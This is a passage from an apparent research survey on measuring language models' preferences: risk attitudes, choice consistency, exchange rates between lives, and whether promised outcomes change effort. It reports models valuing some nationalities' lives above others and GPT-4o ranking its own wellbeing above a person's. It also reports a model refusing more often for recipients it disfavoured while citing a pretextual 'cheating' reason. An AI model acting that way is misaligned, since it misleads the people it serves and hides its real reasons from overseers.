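Changing the wording had a much larger effect on some models. When the prompt gave the same numbers in a compact format, $\beta$ fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral 3, and from 0.0091 to 0.00015 for Llama 3.1 8B, a sixtyfold drop that brought one of the most cautious models close to risk neutrality. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings tested. A single number can therefore describe Gemma 4's attitude to risk reasonably well, but not Llama 3.1 8B's, which depends heavily on the prompt.

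### Newer models and longer answers

Several of the twelve models were already old when the study appeared. Its version of GPT-4o, for example, dates from August 2024. Later evidence suggests that risk aversion is not a general feature of language models. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models a choice between a guaranteed number of game tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. On average, GPT-4.1 was indifferent when the guaranteed amount was 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk neutral.

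Mikaelson and colleagues also tested four leading models in more detail. Reversing the order of the options did not change the indifference points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but it moved Claude Opus 5's by 0.95 tokens. Claude Opus 5 was also the most clearly risk averse of the four. The researchers think that newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. If so, their risk neutrality may show only that they treat the question as arithmetic, much as GPT-3.5 seems to have done with its 100 points. It may also not extend to portfolios, since a question about someone's annual investments calls for more caution than one about game tokens.

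In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. The order of the options strongly influenced models built for ordinary conversation but had almost no effect on reasoning models, which came close to maximizing the expected payoff. Training for mathematical reasoning may explain the difference, because where the researchers could compare open models with and without it, the trained versions behaved like the reasoning models.

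Simply asking a small model to reason before choosing does not have the same effect. Buchanan and Foster tried this with four of their open-weight models. Estimated risk aversion fell in two and rose in the other two, and the position bias grew in all four. Dividing the bias by $\kappa$ converts it into units of expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points when the model answered with one letter and about 14 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B switched from favouring the first position to favouring the second.

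One-letter answers therefore show a model's default choice, which may change if the model reasons before answering. This matters more to someone who asks a reasoning model to manage a portfolio than to someone who wants a quick answer.

### Adding an option that nobody should want

In the conditional logit, the odds between A and B are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(u_A-u_B)/\tau}$$

No other option appears in this formula, so adding or removing C should leave the odds between A and B unchanged. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. A language model can't violate it within a single prompt, but adding a third portfolio changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits for A and B, and the odds between them can change.

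Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both others and measured the change $d$ in the log odds. Their index is $2/(1+e^{|d|})$. Gemma 4's average of 0.122 is the score for a fifteenfold change in the odds, while Llama 3.1 8B's 0.920 corresponds to a change of less than 20%.

Llama scores better on the index, but the irrelevant portfolio shifted its preferences more than Gemma's when the changes are adjusted for each model's scale $\kappa$. The index depends on $\kappa$ because a model with large logit gaps also tends to have large changes in them. Dividing each change by the model's $\kappa$ converts it roughly to percentage points of return, which gives 1.8 for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

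A model can keep the same ranking while the strength of its preference changes a great deal. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score of 0.503 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. In the sample question, the model's predicted odds of choosing the riskier portfolio over the safer one were about 4 to 1, or 80%. A threefold change would move that share to 57% or 92%, so the riskier portfolio would stay ahead either way. A researcher who used the logits to measure how strongly the model prefers the riskier portfolio would get a different answer for each menu.

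The same thing happens outside finance. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing that option, which had attracted hardly any probability, might change the figures to 75% and 15%, so the odds between those two answers would fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

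*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a larger test of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed answer. The tasks included sorting bank customers' messages by topic. Adding an unrelated option that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed the odds between the two leading answers by more than a fifth, even after the researchers balanced the order of the options. Replacing the list with a separate yes-or-no question for each option nearly eliminated the effect but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

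Breaking this rule is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The rule keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, which implies a probability of one third for each vehicle. A sensible traveller would still take the car half the time and split the rest between the buses. Rajput and colleagues found that Jev came close to this pattern. When they added a paraphrase of a wrong answer, the right answer's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. The same reasoning doesn't justify breaking the rule in the investment test, because a portfolio that is worse than both of the others should take almost nothing from either.

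### Setting a preference by fine-tuning

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen attitudes: near neutrality, with a target $\beta^*$ of 0.0001, and moderate risk aversion, with a target of 0.0045. For each training menu, they calculated the logit gap that an agent with the target attitude should have,

$$\kappa\,(\Delta\mu - \beta^*\Delta R), \qquad R = \sigma^2 + \mu^2$$

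where $\Delta$ is the value for A minus the value for B. Training adjusted the model to bring its own gap closer to this one. The moderately cautious version took less than an hour to train.

On menus that the models had not seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by the standard errors it reports, each estimate is more than three standard errors from its target. The differences are tiny for practical purposes.

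The trained versions also passed most of the other tests. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to at least 0.987, and the near-neutral version scored 0.948 on irrelevant alternatives. Some improvement was to be expected, because the training penalised favouring a position and changing the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appeared. Earlier runs that aimed mainly at the target utility scored only 0.355 and 0.587 on irrelevant alternatives.

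Recovering a known attitude to risk is a useful check on the estimation method, since nobody knows the true attitude of an ordinary model. But the researchers trained the model on the same quadratic formula that the estimator assumes, so the check doesn't show how well the method would work on a model whose attitude to risk takes another form.

Models can also be trained to follow other utility functions, though these are harder to identify from a model's choices. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) first fitted a range of standard formulas to six small models' choices between lotteries. The best formula for each model predicted between 60% and 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, so for some models no formula predicted well. They then fine-tuned the models towards six chosen utility functions, one of them strongly risk-seeking. With the better of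 two training methods, the models usually agreed with the target function on 85% to 98% of new lotteries. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt instead of fine-tuning did not work.

Wang, Li and Chen's training on lotteries mainly changed the models' attitude to gambles with money, rather than to risk in general. On a questionnaire covering five areas of life, the models' answers about financial risks changed much more than their answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life.

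Researchers have also shifted models' social preferences. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to follow explicit economic and moral utility functions in games. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models preferred to split money equally, but moved towards maximizing their own payoff when the prompt hid the social context. A model's preferences may therefore depend on who writes the prompt as well as who trains the model.

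A model's investment preferences predict its choices even though the model's owner can set them, so someone who lets a model invest their money has good reason to measure them. But the measurement applies to only one version of the model, and the owner can make it obsolete with another hour of training. A company that sells investments could also set the model's preferences to serve the company's interests, and a consistency test would not reveal this.

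Economists often go further and treat a person's choices as evidence of what is good for that person. This step is much harder to justify for the fine-tuned Llama. Its $\beta$ is near 0.0045 because two researchers chose that number, and a second copy trained towards 0.0001 fits its own utility function just as well. An outside cause alone doesn't disqualify a preference, since upbringing and advertising shape people's tastes too, but the two copies' choices give no reason to think that either would be better off with the portfolio it picks.

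## Language models choosing between states of the world

A model can answer questions about points and portfolios consistently by doing arithmetic, but arithmetic won't help it choose between "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between hundreds of events like these. They found that a single utility function predicted most of the larger models' choices, and concluded that such models have value systems of their own. In a later test built on the same events, models often chose an event over an alternative and then rejected an improved version of that event.

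### From answers to utilities

The main experiments used 500 outcomes, each described in a sentence. Some were personal, such as receiving $10 or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others were global, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. The researchers presented two outcomes at a time as "observations about the state of the world", asked the model which implied state it would prefer, and told it to reply with only A or B. They asked each question 10 times in each order, at a temperature of 1, and recorded the share of the 20 answers that favoured each outcome.

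Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, or 7%. Their program first paired each outcome with two others picked at random and roughly estimated every utility. It then repeatedly chose pairs with similar estimates, favouring outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons, and updated the estimates. Once a kayak is near the top of the list and an asteroid is at the bottom, comparing the two adds almost no information.

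The researchers fitted Thurstone's model to the answers, using a separate mean and variance for each outcome, or 1,000 parameters in total. They then checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the language model's majority choice in randomly drawn pairs left out of the fitting.

Averaging over both orders makes position bias count as indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered A, whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering A, and they show that averaging the two orders improves the fit for many models.

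A fixed bias towards A would produce the same answers whenever it was stronger than the preference between the options. Suppose GPT-4o also always answered A when the sum was $4,000. The averaging would then count it as indifferent between the car and each sum. But if it truly valued each sum exactly as much as the car, it would also be indifferent between $3,000 and $4,000, whereas it would presumably choose $4,000.

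### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues compared the models with a program that answered A or B at random. They measured scale by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so "scale" here means ability more than size.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o | Correlation with exam score, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
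| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.79 |
| Accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |

Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome. Random answers score above 50% on average because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. The researchers use confidence as a stand-in for completeness. But completeness allows indifference, so an agent indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and low confidence. The measure shows that larger models are more decisive.

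The other two measures bear more directly on coherence. The paper's text gives the chance of a cycle as below 1% for the largest models. Its figure for GPT-4o is higher, at 2.5%, but that is still far below the rate for random answers. The 92% accuracy on new pairs is also strong evidence that GPT-4o's answers follow a common ranking, since random answers can't produce it.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. An agent that maximizes expected utility values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 0.4 and nothing has a utility of −0.8, this lottery should have a utility of −0.2. The researchers fitted utilities to lotteries as they had to other outcomes, and measured how far these were from the calculated averages. The error tended to be smaller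 in models with higher exam scores (a correlation of −0.87). The correlation was weaker (−0.68) when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of a future election.

This test is slightly stricter than expected-utility theory requires. Noise affects the size of the fitted utilities, so an agent could fail the test even if it correctly averages its utilities on some other scale.

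The team also asked open-ended questions, such as which one painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore predict more than choices between A and B, although these questions were also hypothetical.

### Looking for utilities inside the model

A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations, to predict the fitted mean and variance of each outcome's utility. The probe predicted choices barely better than chance in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but nearly as accurately as the fitted utilities did in Llama 3.3 70B.

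The activations were recorded while each model read a single outcome, so the larger model had information about that outcome's rank before it saw an alternative. This doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose. A model that had learned which events people welcome would carry much the same information, whether or not it had preferences. A better test would be to change the activations and see whether the choices change.

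### Training towards a citizens' vote

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They had Llama 3.3 70B play people with profiles drawn from US census data, and six of these "citizens" voted on each question. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to minimize

$$-p\log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B)$$

where $p$ is the share of citizens who voted for A. This is smallest when the model's own probability of answering A equals $p$. A second term kept the model's activations close to their original values, so that it would not lose its other abilities.

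The model agreed with the citizens' majority on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. The training and test questions came from the same 373 outcomes, each of which appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The result therefore shows that the new preferences carried over to new pairs of these outcomes, but it provides little evidence about whether they would carry over to new outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also report that the model moved away from the other models' shared position on US policy proposals. The model named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of open-ended questions before training and 30.0% afterwards.

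### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed results concern how GPT-4o values different people's lives. Mazeika and colleagues gave models outcomes that varied both a group, such as people from one country, and the number of people saved. For each group $X$, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They left out groups that the curve fitted poorly. To find how many people from country $Y$ are worth as much to the model as $N$ people from country $X$, one sets the two utilities equal and solves for the unknown number $M$. If both curves have the same slope $a$, the answer is

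$$\frac{M}{N} = e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$$

By this method, GPT-4o was "willing to trade off" about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by Arctotherium, repeats the method on newer models and puts GPT-4o's rate between American and Nigerian lives at about 20 to 1.

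These ratios depend on the slope as well as on the preference between groups. Suppose both fitted standard deviations are 1. With a slope of 1, a ratio of 10 requires a utility gap of 2.3, and the model would save the favoured group 95% of the time when the groups were the same size. With a slope of 0.1, the same ratio requires a gap of only 0.23, and the model would save the favoured group 56% of the time. So a ratio of 10 to 1 can mean that a model strongly favours one nationality, or that it slightly favours one and its choices depend little on how many people are saved.

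Critics raised a more basic objection in February 2025, soon after the first version of the paper appeared. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4o would advise a government to sacrifice nearly 10 Americans to save one Japanese person, give Japanese lives ten times the weight when comparing charities, or accept more deaths among American employees if it ran a company, though a reader might take the claim to mean any of these. A more direct test would give the model such decisions in a simulation and change only the nationalities.

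Mazeika and colleagues also asked the model which observation it would prefer, which resembles asking which piece of news it would rather hear. News that 500 people have survived a terminal illness also implies that 500 people had one, and how bad that is depends on what the model already assumed. The researchers acknowledge that the outcomes are relative to an unstated baseline, which may differ between models. They give the example of a model that already believes cancer has been cured, and so puts little value on news of a cure.

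One critic reran the experiment with wording that made it clear that the people in the option not chosen would die. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from about 6.2 to 1.7, and its rate between Christian and atheist lives from 5.9 to 1.4. The model still favoured the same groups, but most of the apparent difference in value disappeared.

Mazeika and colleagues' checks don't rule this out. They found that utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, changed the phrasing and the option labels, or put the questions after a long programming task. But a correlation across very different outcomes can stay high even if the smaller gaps between countries change a lot. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-4o favours some nationalities when it answers this kind of question, but not any particular exchange rate or a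 prediction of what the model would do with lives at stake.

### Making an outcome better

In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model that prefers one outcome to another still prefers that outcome after it is improved, as the model normally should.

They started from Mazeika and colleagues' list, which by their count has 510 outcomes in 30 categories, and removed those that had no clear direction of improvement or differed only in quantity. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones by changing a single valued feature. For instance, the versions of an outcome about receiving a generator might range from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. The researchers call each set of seven versions a ladder.

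Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked 146 ladders. The two main checks required GPT-5.5 to choose the better version in at least 95% of direct comparisons and to put all seven versions in the intended order. A third check tested whether each step changed only the intended feature. Only 9 ladders clearly passed it and 22 failed, but the researchers did not exclude the 115 inconclusive ones on this basis. After all three checks, 100 ladders remained.

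The researchers compared every version with the same 30 statements, asking each question 10 times in each order at a temperature of 0. That made about 420,000 questions per model. Each ladder and comparison statement together give a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate this with two curves:

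| Version | 1 (worst) | 2 | 3 | 4 (original) | 5 | 6 | 7 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Failing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The share of curves that pass is the model's strict-monotonicity score. For the six models tested both with and without reasoning, the table also gives the share of curves with a statistically detectable upward trend:

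| Model | Strict score, no reasoning | Strict score, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

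The models usually chose the better version when directly comparing two versions of the same outcome. GPT-5.4 Standard without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time. Yet in most of its curves, a better version did worse against an outside statement than a poorer version did. The model's choices form a cycle if it prefers the better version to the poorer one, the poorer one to the statement, and the statement to the better one.

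### How strict the test is

One changed answer out of 20 can be enough to fail a curve. A model whose true probabilities of choosing each version exactly match the passing curve has perfectly ordered preferences. If its 20 answers are independent, chance alone would still make at least one win rate fall below the previous one more than half the time.

Sampling noise should be smaller than this in the actual experiment, because at a temperature of 0 a model mostly repeats its answer. Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were usually close to 0% or 100%, which suggests that many of the failures are real reversals. Some failures may still come from neighbouring versions that the models could barely tell apart.

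The test is lenient in another respect, because a flat curve passes. A model that always rejected the generator, however good it was, would get a perfect score against that statement. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest strict score, but only 58.0% of its curves show a detectable upward trend, so at least 22% must have passed without one. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with an upward trend in all six models, so part of its benefit may come from more decisive choices and flatter curves.

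By the researchers' less strict measures, most models respond to improvements. Across all 16 model configurations, 77.2% of curves had a detectable upward trend. A curve that moves in only one direction explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average, though this measure scores steadily falling curves as highly as rising ones. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to 80% of the pairs in each ladder and used it to predict the rest. Including the version number significantly improved the predictions for 95.1% of ladders. So an improvement usually helps an outcome win, but not reliably at every step.

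Scores also varied by subject. Among models with reasoning, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that scores vary because models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the two categories contain only four and three ladders, respectively.

### Why a good fit can coexist with failed ladders

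The two studies test different kinds of generalization. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own utility, estimated from about 36 comparisons, and predicted choices between new pairs of the same outcomes. Their method assigns no utility to an outcome outside the list. If GPT-4o ranked an excellent generator below an ordinary one, the method could give the excellent generator a lower utility and still fit every choice. Ajayi and colleagues know in advance which version should rank higher, so the same ranking would count as a failure in their study.

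The accuracy figures are also less far apart than they look. A model that follows a fitted ranking in 92% of pairs departs from it in 8%. A ladder curve involves seven pairs, and if departures were independent, the chance of getting through all seven without one would be

$$0.92^7 \approx 0.56$$

The average strict score in Ajayi and colleagues' study was 59.5%. The comparison is rough, because the models and outcomes differ and a departure doesn't always lower the win rate. But it shows that a utility function can predict individual choices well even when about half of all seven-step sequences contain at least one choice it fails to predict.

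The findings on scale are harder to reconcile. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 Standard with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Most of the models Ajayi and colleagues tested are newer and more capable than those in the earlier study, so coherence might rise with ability and then level off. Llama's score counts against that explanation, unless many of its passing curves were flat. Developers may also have trained the smaller GPT-5.4 models on the larger one's answers, which would make size a poor guide. The ladder results are good evidence against a general rule that larger models have more coherent preferences, but they don't overturn the earlier finding that larger models' choices within a fixed list are easier to predict.

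### Reasoning and the axioms of expected utility

Reasoning raised the strict score of five of the six models in the table and lowered that of the sixth, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, by almost nine percentage points. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning scored higher than GPT-5.4 Standard without it.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in *Sparks of Rationality*. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering more often satisfied four conditions that together guarantee that an agent's choices fit expected-utility theory. The conditions are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't reverse the preference between them. For example, an agent that prefers a kayak to a bicycle should also prefer a 50% chance of a kayak to a 50% chance of a bicycle, if it gets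 a horse otherwise in both cases.

Tak and colleagues go too far in concluding that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded". Most of the models that gave Buchanan and Foster one-letter answers about portfolios made nearly perfectly transitive choices. Some of Tak and colleagues' tasks also stated a clear goal, so part of the improvement with reasoning may come from following instructions more accurately.

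They examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, in more detail. When it chose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded the sum. A prompt that induced mild fear stopped it from gambling altogether, even when the gamble was worth more on average. Prompts and internal changes that induced emotions lowered its compliance with the four conditions only modestly, so a model can remain fairly coherent while its preferences change drastically.

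A model can satisfy all four conditions just by multiplying sums of money by their probabilities, but most of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes contain no amount to multiply. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini still failed about a quarter of its curves on the ladders built from those outcomes.

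## Whether preferred outcomes make language models work harder

Economists call the answer to a hypothetical question a stated preference, and use "revealed" for choices with real consequences. A purchase is good evidence of a preference partly because the shopper gives up money that could have bought something else. A language model gives up nothing when it picks the survival of 60 giant pandas over the survival of one cockroach. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities therefore summarize stated preferences, even though they come from choices between two outcomes.

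One way to test a preference is to see how hard an agent will work for the outcome. Economists often pay people for tedious work, such as counting the zeros in a table, because people tend to work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied this idea to language models. They promised each model an outcome it had ranked high or low in return for doing a job well, and compared the quality of the work.

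### A writing competition with a promised outcome

Zhou and Ackerman used forced choices and Thurstone's model, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, to fit utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four lists: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. Saving more members of a group also almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer, so the rankings were orderly enough for a fair test.

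Each model then entered invented competitions, writing persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese into English. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the judges chose the model's entry. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. In one example, the essay was about bike lanes and the prize was a conservation project that would save 60 giant pandas.

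Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. They compared the entries in both orders and could declare a tie. More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in ties. In the other 3,865, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%.

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome. This is weak evidence on its own, because each combination had only about 138 decided pairs on average, so its win rate would have had to reach about 64% to pass the researchers' test. The overall interval is more informative, because it is consistent with an average advantage of three or four percentage points but not a large one.

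### What did change the quality

The result could also have meant that the judges couldn't recognize better work, or that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by changing other parts of the prompt. They first compared two prompts that both promised funding for a children's hospital, only one of which ended with a plea to use "the maximum care and effort available". They then compared describing the model as "world-class" at the task with describing it as "skilled". Finally, they compared prompts with a harmful cause, such as research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, with prompts that promised no outcome, and excluded refusals.

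The table shows how often the version named first won, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
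| Harmful cause or no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The plea had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the "world-class" role had one in 10. Part of the plea's effect came from length, since it made the incident reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer entries. But after the researchers adjusted for length, the essays written with the plea still had deeper arguments and the reports had more concrete follow-up actions, according to another model that compared the texts without being told which prompt had produced them.

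The models could therefore write better entries, and the judges could tell when they did. Entries written for preferred outcomes also did no better than entries written for the children's hospital without the plea, winning 48.6% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman found no benefit on tests with objective answers either. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the models solved 57.7% of the problems with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none. This result adds little evidence about whether preferences affect effort, because pleas for effort didn't improve scores on it either, according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment.

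### Why the promises had no effect

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the models' rankings are evaluations that don't motivate them. People, too, can rank things they don't intend to work for. If this is right, promising a preferred outcome should not improve a model's work, however large the gap in utility and however long the model thinks about the promise. The results mostly fit this prediction. Allowing the models to reason before writing their essays made no difference, and larger utility gaps did not reliably raise the preferred side's win rate. In the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time, but they trace this to policies that the models had ranked very low. The models seem to have written worse entries for those policies rather than better ones for the policies they liked.

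Another possibility is that training teaches models to work equally hard whatever is at stake. Ordinary rewards would then make no difference, but a plea for effort could still raise effort, because training also teaches models to follow instructions. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) also found that offering money made almost no difference. The study tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure people's effort, such as addition, sudoku and copying distorted text. The models' average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when it offered no pay.

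Language models don't always work as hard as they can when they write, as Zhou and Ackerman showed by pleading with them for effort. Belotti and colleagues argue that models have "no effort margin to adjust" and always work as hard as their design allows, which may be true of addition.

The existing experiments can't easily distinguish a model that works equally hard whatever the outcome from one that lacks motivation. If training in helpfulness suppresses a motive, preferred outcomes should increase effort more in models with less of that training. Zhou and Ackerman tested only models already trained to follow instructions.

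The models may also not have believed that anyone would fund the outcomes. If so, a harmful cause should have had no effect either, but it made the work worse. According to the post, the models also accepted the promise in their written reasoning much more often than they doubted it. The effect of harmful causes is weaker evidence that the models believed the promise than it seems, because developers train models not to help with bioweapons. A model might therefore respond badly to the word even if it thought the competition was invented. A better test would offer something the model can confirm it has received, such as a real option to leave a conversation.

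The harmful causes also limit the conclusion. The models would almost certainly have ranked bioweapons research below saving pandas, so an outcome they disliked did affect their work. But the main comparison was mostly between a good outcome and a better one, because even the low-ranked outcomes in three of the four lists were good, such as saving a single cockroach. The results would fit a model that works to the same standard for any acceptable purpose and does worse for a harmful one. Many professional translators might do the same, but Zhou and Ackerman did not test people.

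### Reported motivation and discouraging prompts

Some evidence from older models suggests that motivation matters. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks. When the models chose between two tasks in separate conversations, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. A model's rating before a task also had a correlation of 0.33 with the quality of its answer.

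That correlation doesn't show that motivation improved the work. The tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion, and a model may give a task a low rating because it can't do it well.

Nahum and colleagues also changed the prompts. Describing a task as futile or meaningless made the answers shorter and worse, but one of these prompts told the model that there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to put in less effort. A promised reward of $1,000 raised the models' motivation ratings without consistently improving their work. Threatening them with a loss of money made their answers longer. Belotti and colleagues could not have detected this effect because they tested only a promised gain.

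Choosing a task differs from working for a promised outcome because the model can get what it chose by starting the task. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that models have strong and stable preferences about how they spend their time, including an aversion to tedious work, which developers had no obvious reason to train into them. A model could have such preferences even if a promise to save pandas never improved its essays.

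### Advice, refusals and performance

A model's preference ranking can influence its advice even if it doesn't make the model work harder. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models a series of choices between two donation recipients, taken from a list of 72. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give to. The ranking implied by this advice closely matched each model's own, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

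All five models also refused to give advice more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low. The researchers measured this by repeating each question until the model answered and counting the attempts.

The ranking had much less effect on the quality of the models' work. Slama and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. In the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The researchers found no effect on longer research and hacking tasks, but they used too few tasks and recipients to detect a small one.

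The close match between rankings and advice is not surprising, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own rankings. The match is therefore little evidence that the models want to help their favourite recipients. It does count against the suggestion in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* that preferences which seem misaligned are probably not a safety concern, because a model can recommend charities unequally to the people who consult it even if it isn't willing to work harder for one nationality than another.

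The reasons models give for refusing can also hide the role of their preferences. One model refused to answer the reading questions more often when the money would go to a recipient it ranked low. In those cases it was also more likely to object that answering would be cheating, even though who receives the money doesn't affect whether answering is cheating.

### Generous in questionnaires, selfish in games

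*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over from questionnaires to games played with a partner. Three open-weight models answered 15 sets of questions about sharing money and protecting the environment, then played three games: contributing to a shared fund, preventing a collective loss and using a resource that could run out.

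To compare the two settings, the researchers fitted the same utility function to both. Leaving out a scale factor, it is

$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

Here $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ is its partner's, and $E$ is the benefit to the environment. The altruism parameter $\theta_a$ is the share of the weight on earnings that goes to the partner. The other parameters set the importance of earnings, equality and the environment.

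Suppose each token that a model puts into the shared fund returns 0.4 tokens to the model and 0.8 to its partner. Contributing one token then leaves the model with 0.6 fewer tokens and its partner with 0.8 more. If the other parts of the formula don't matter, a model with $\theta_a = 0.5$ should contribute, since $0.5 \times 0.8$ is more than $0.5 \times 0.6$, while a model with $\theta_a = 0$ should keep the token.

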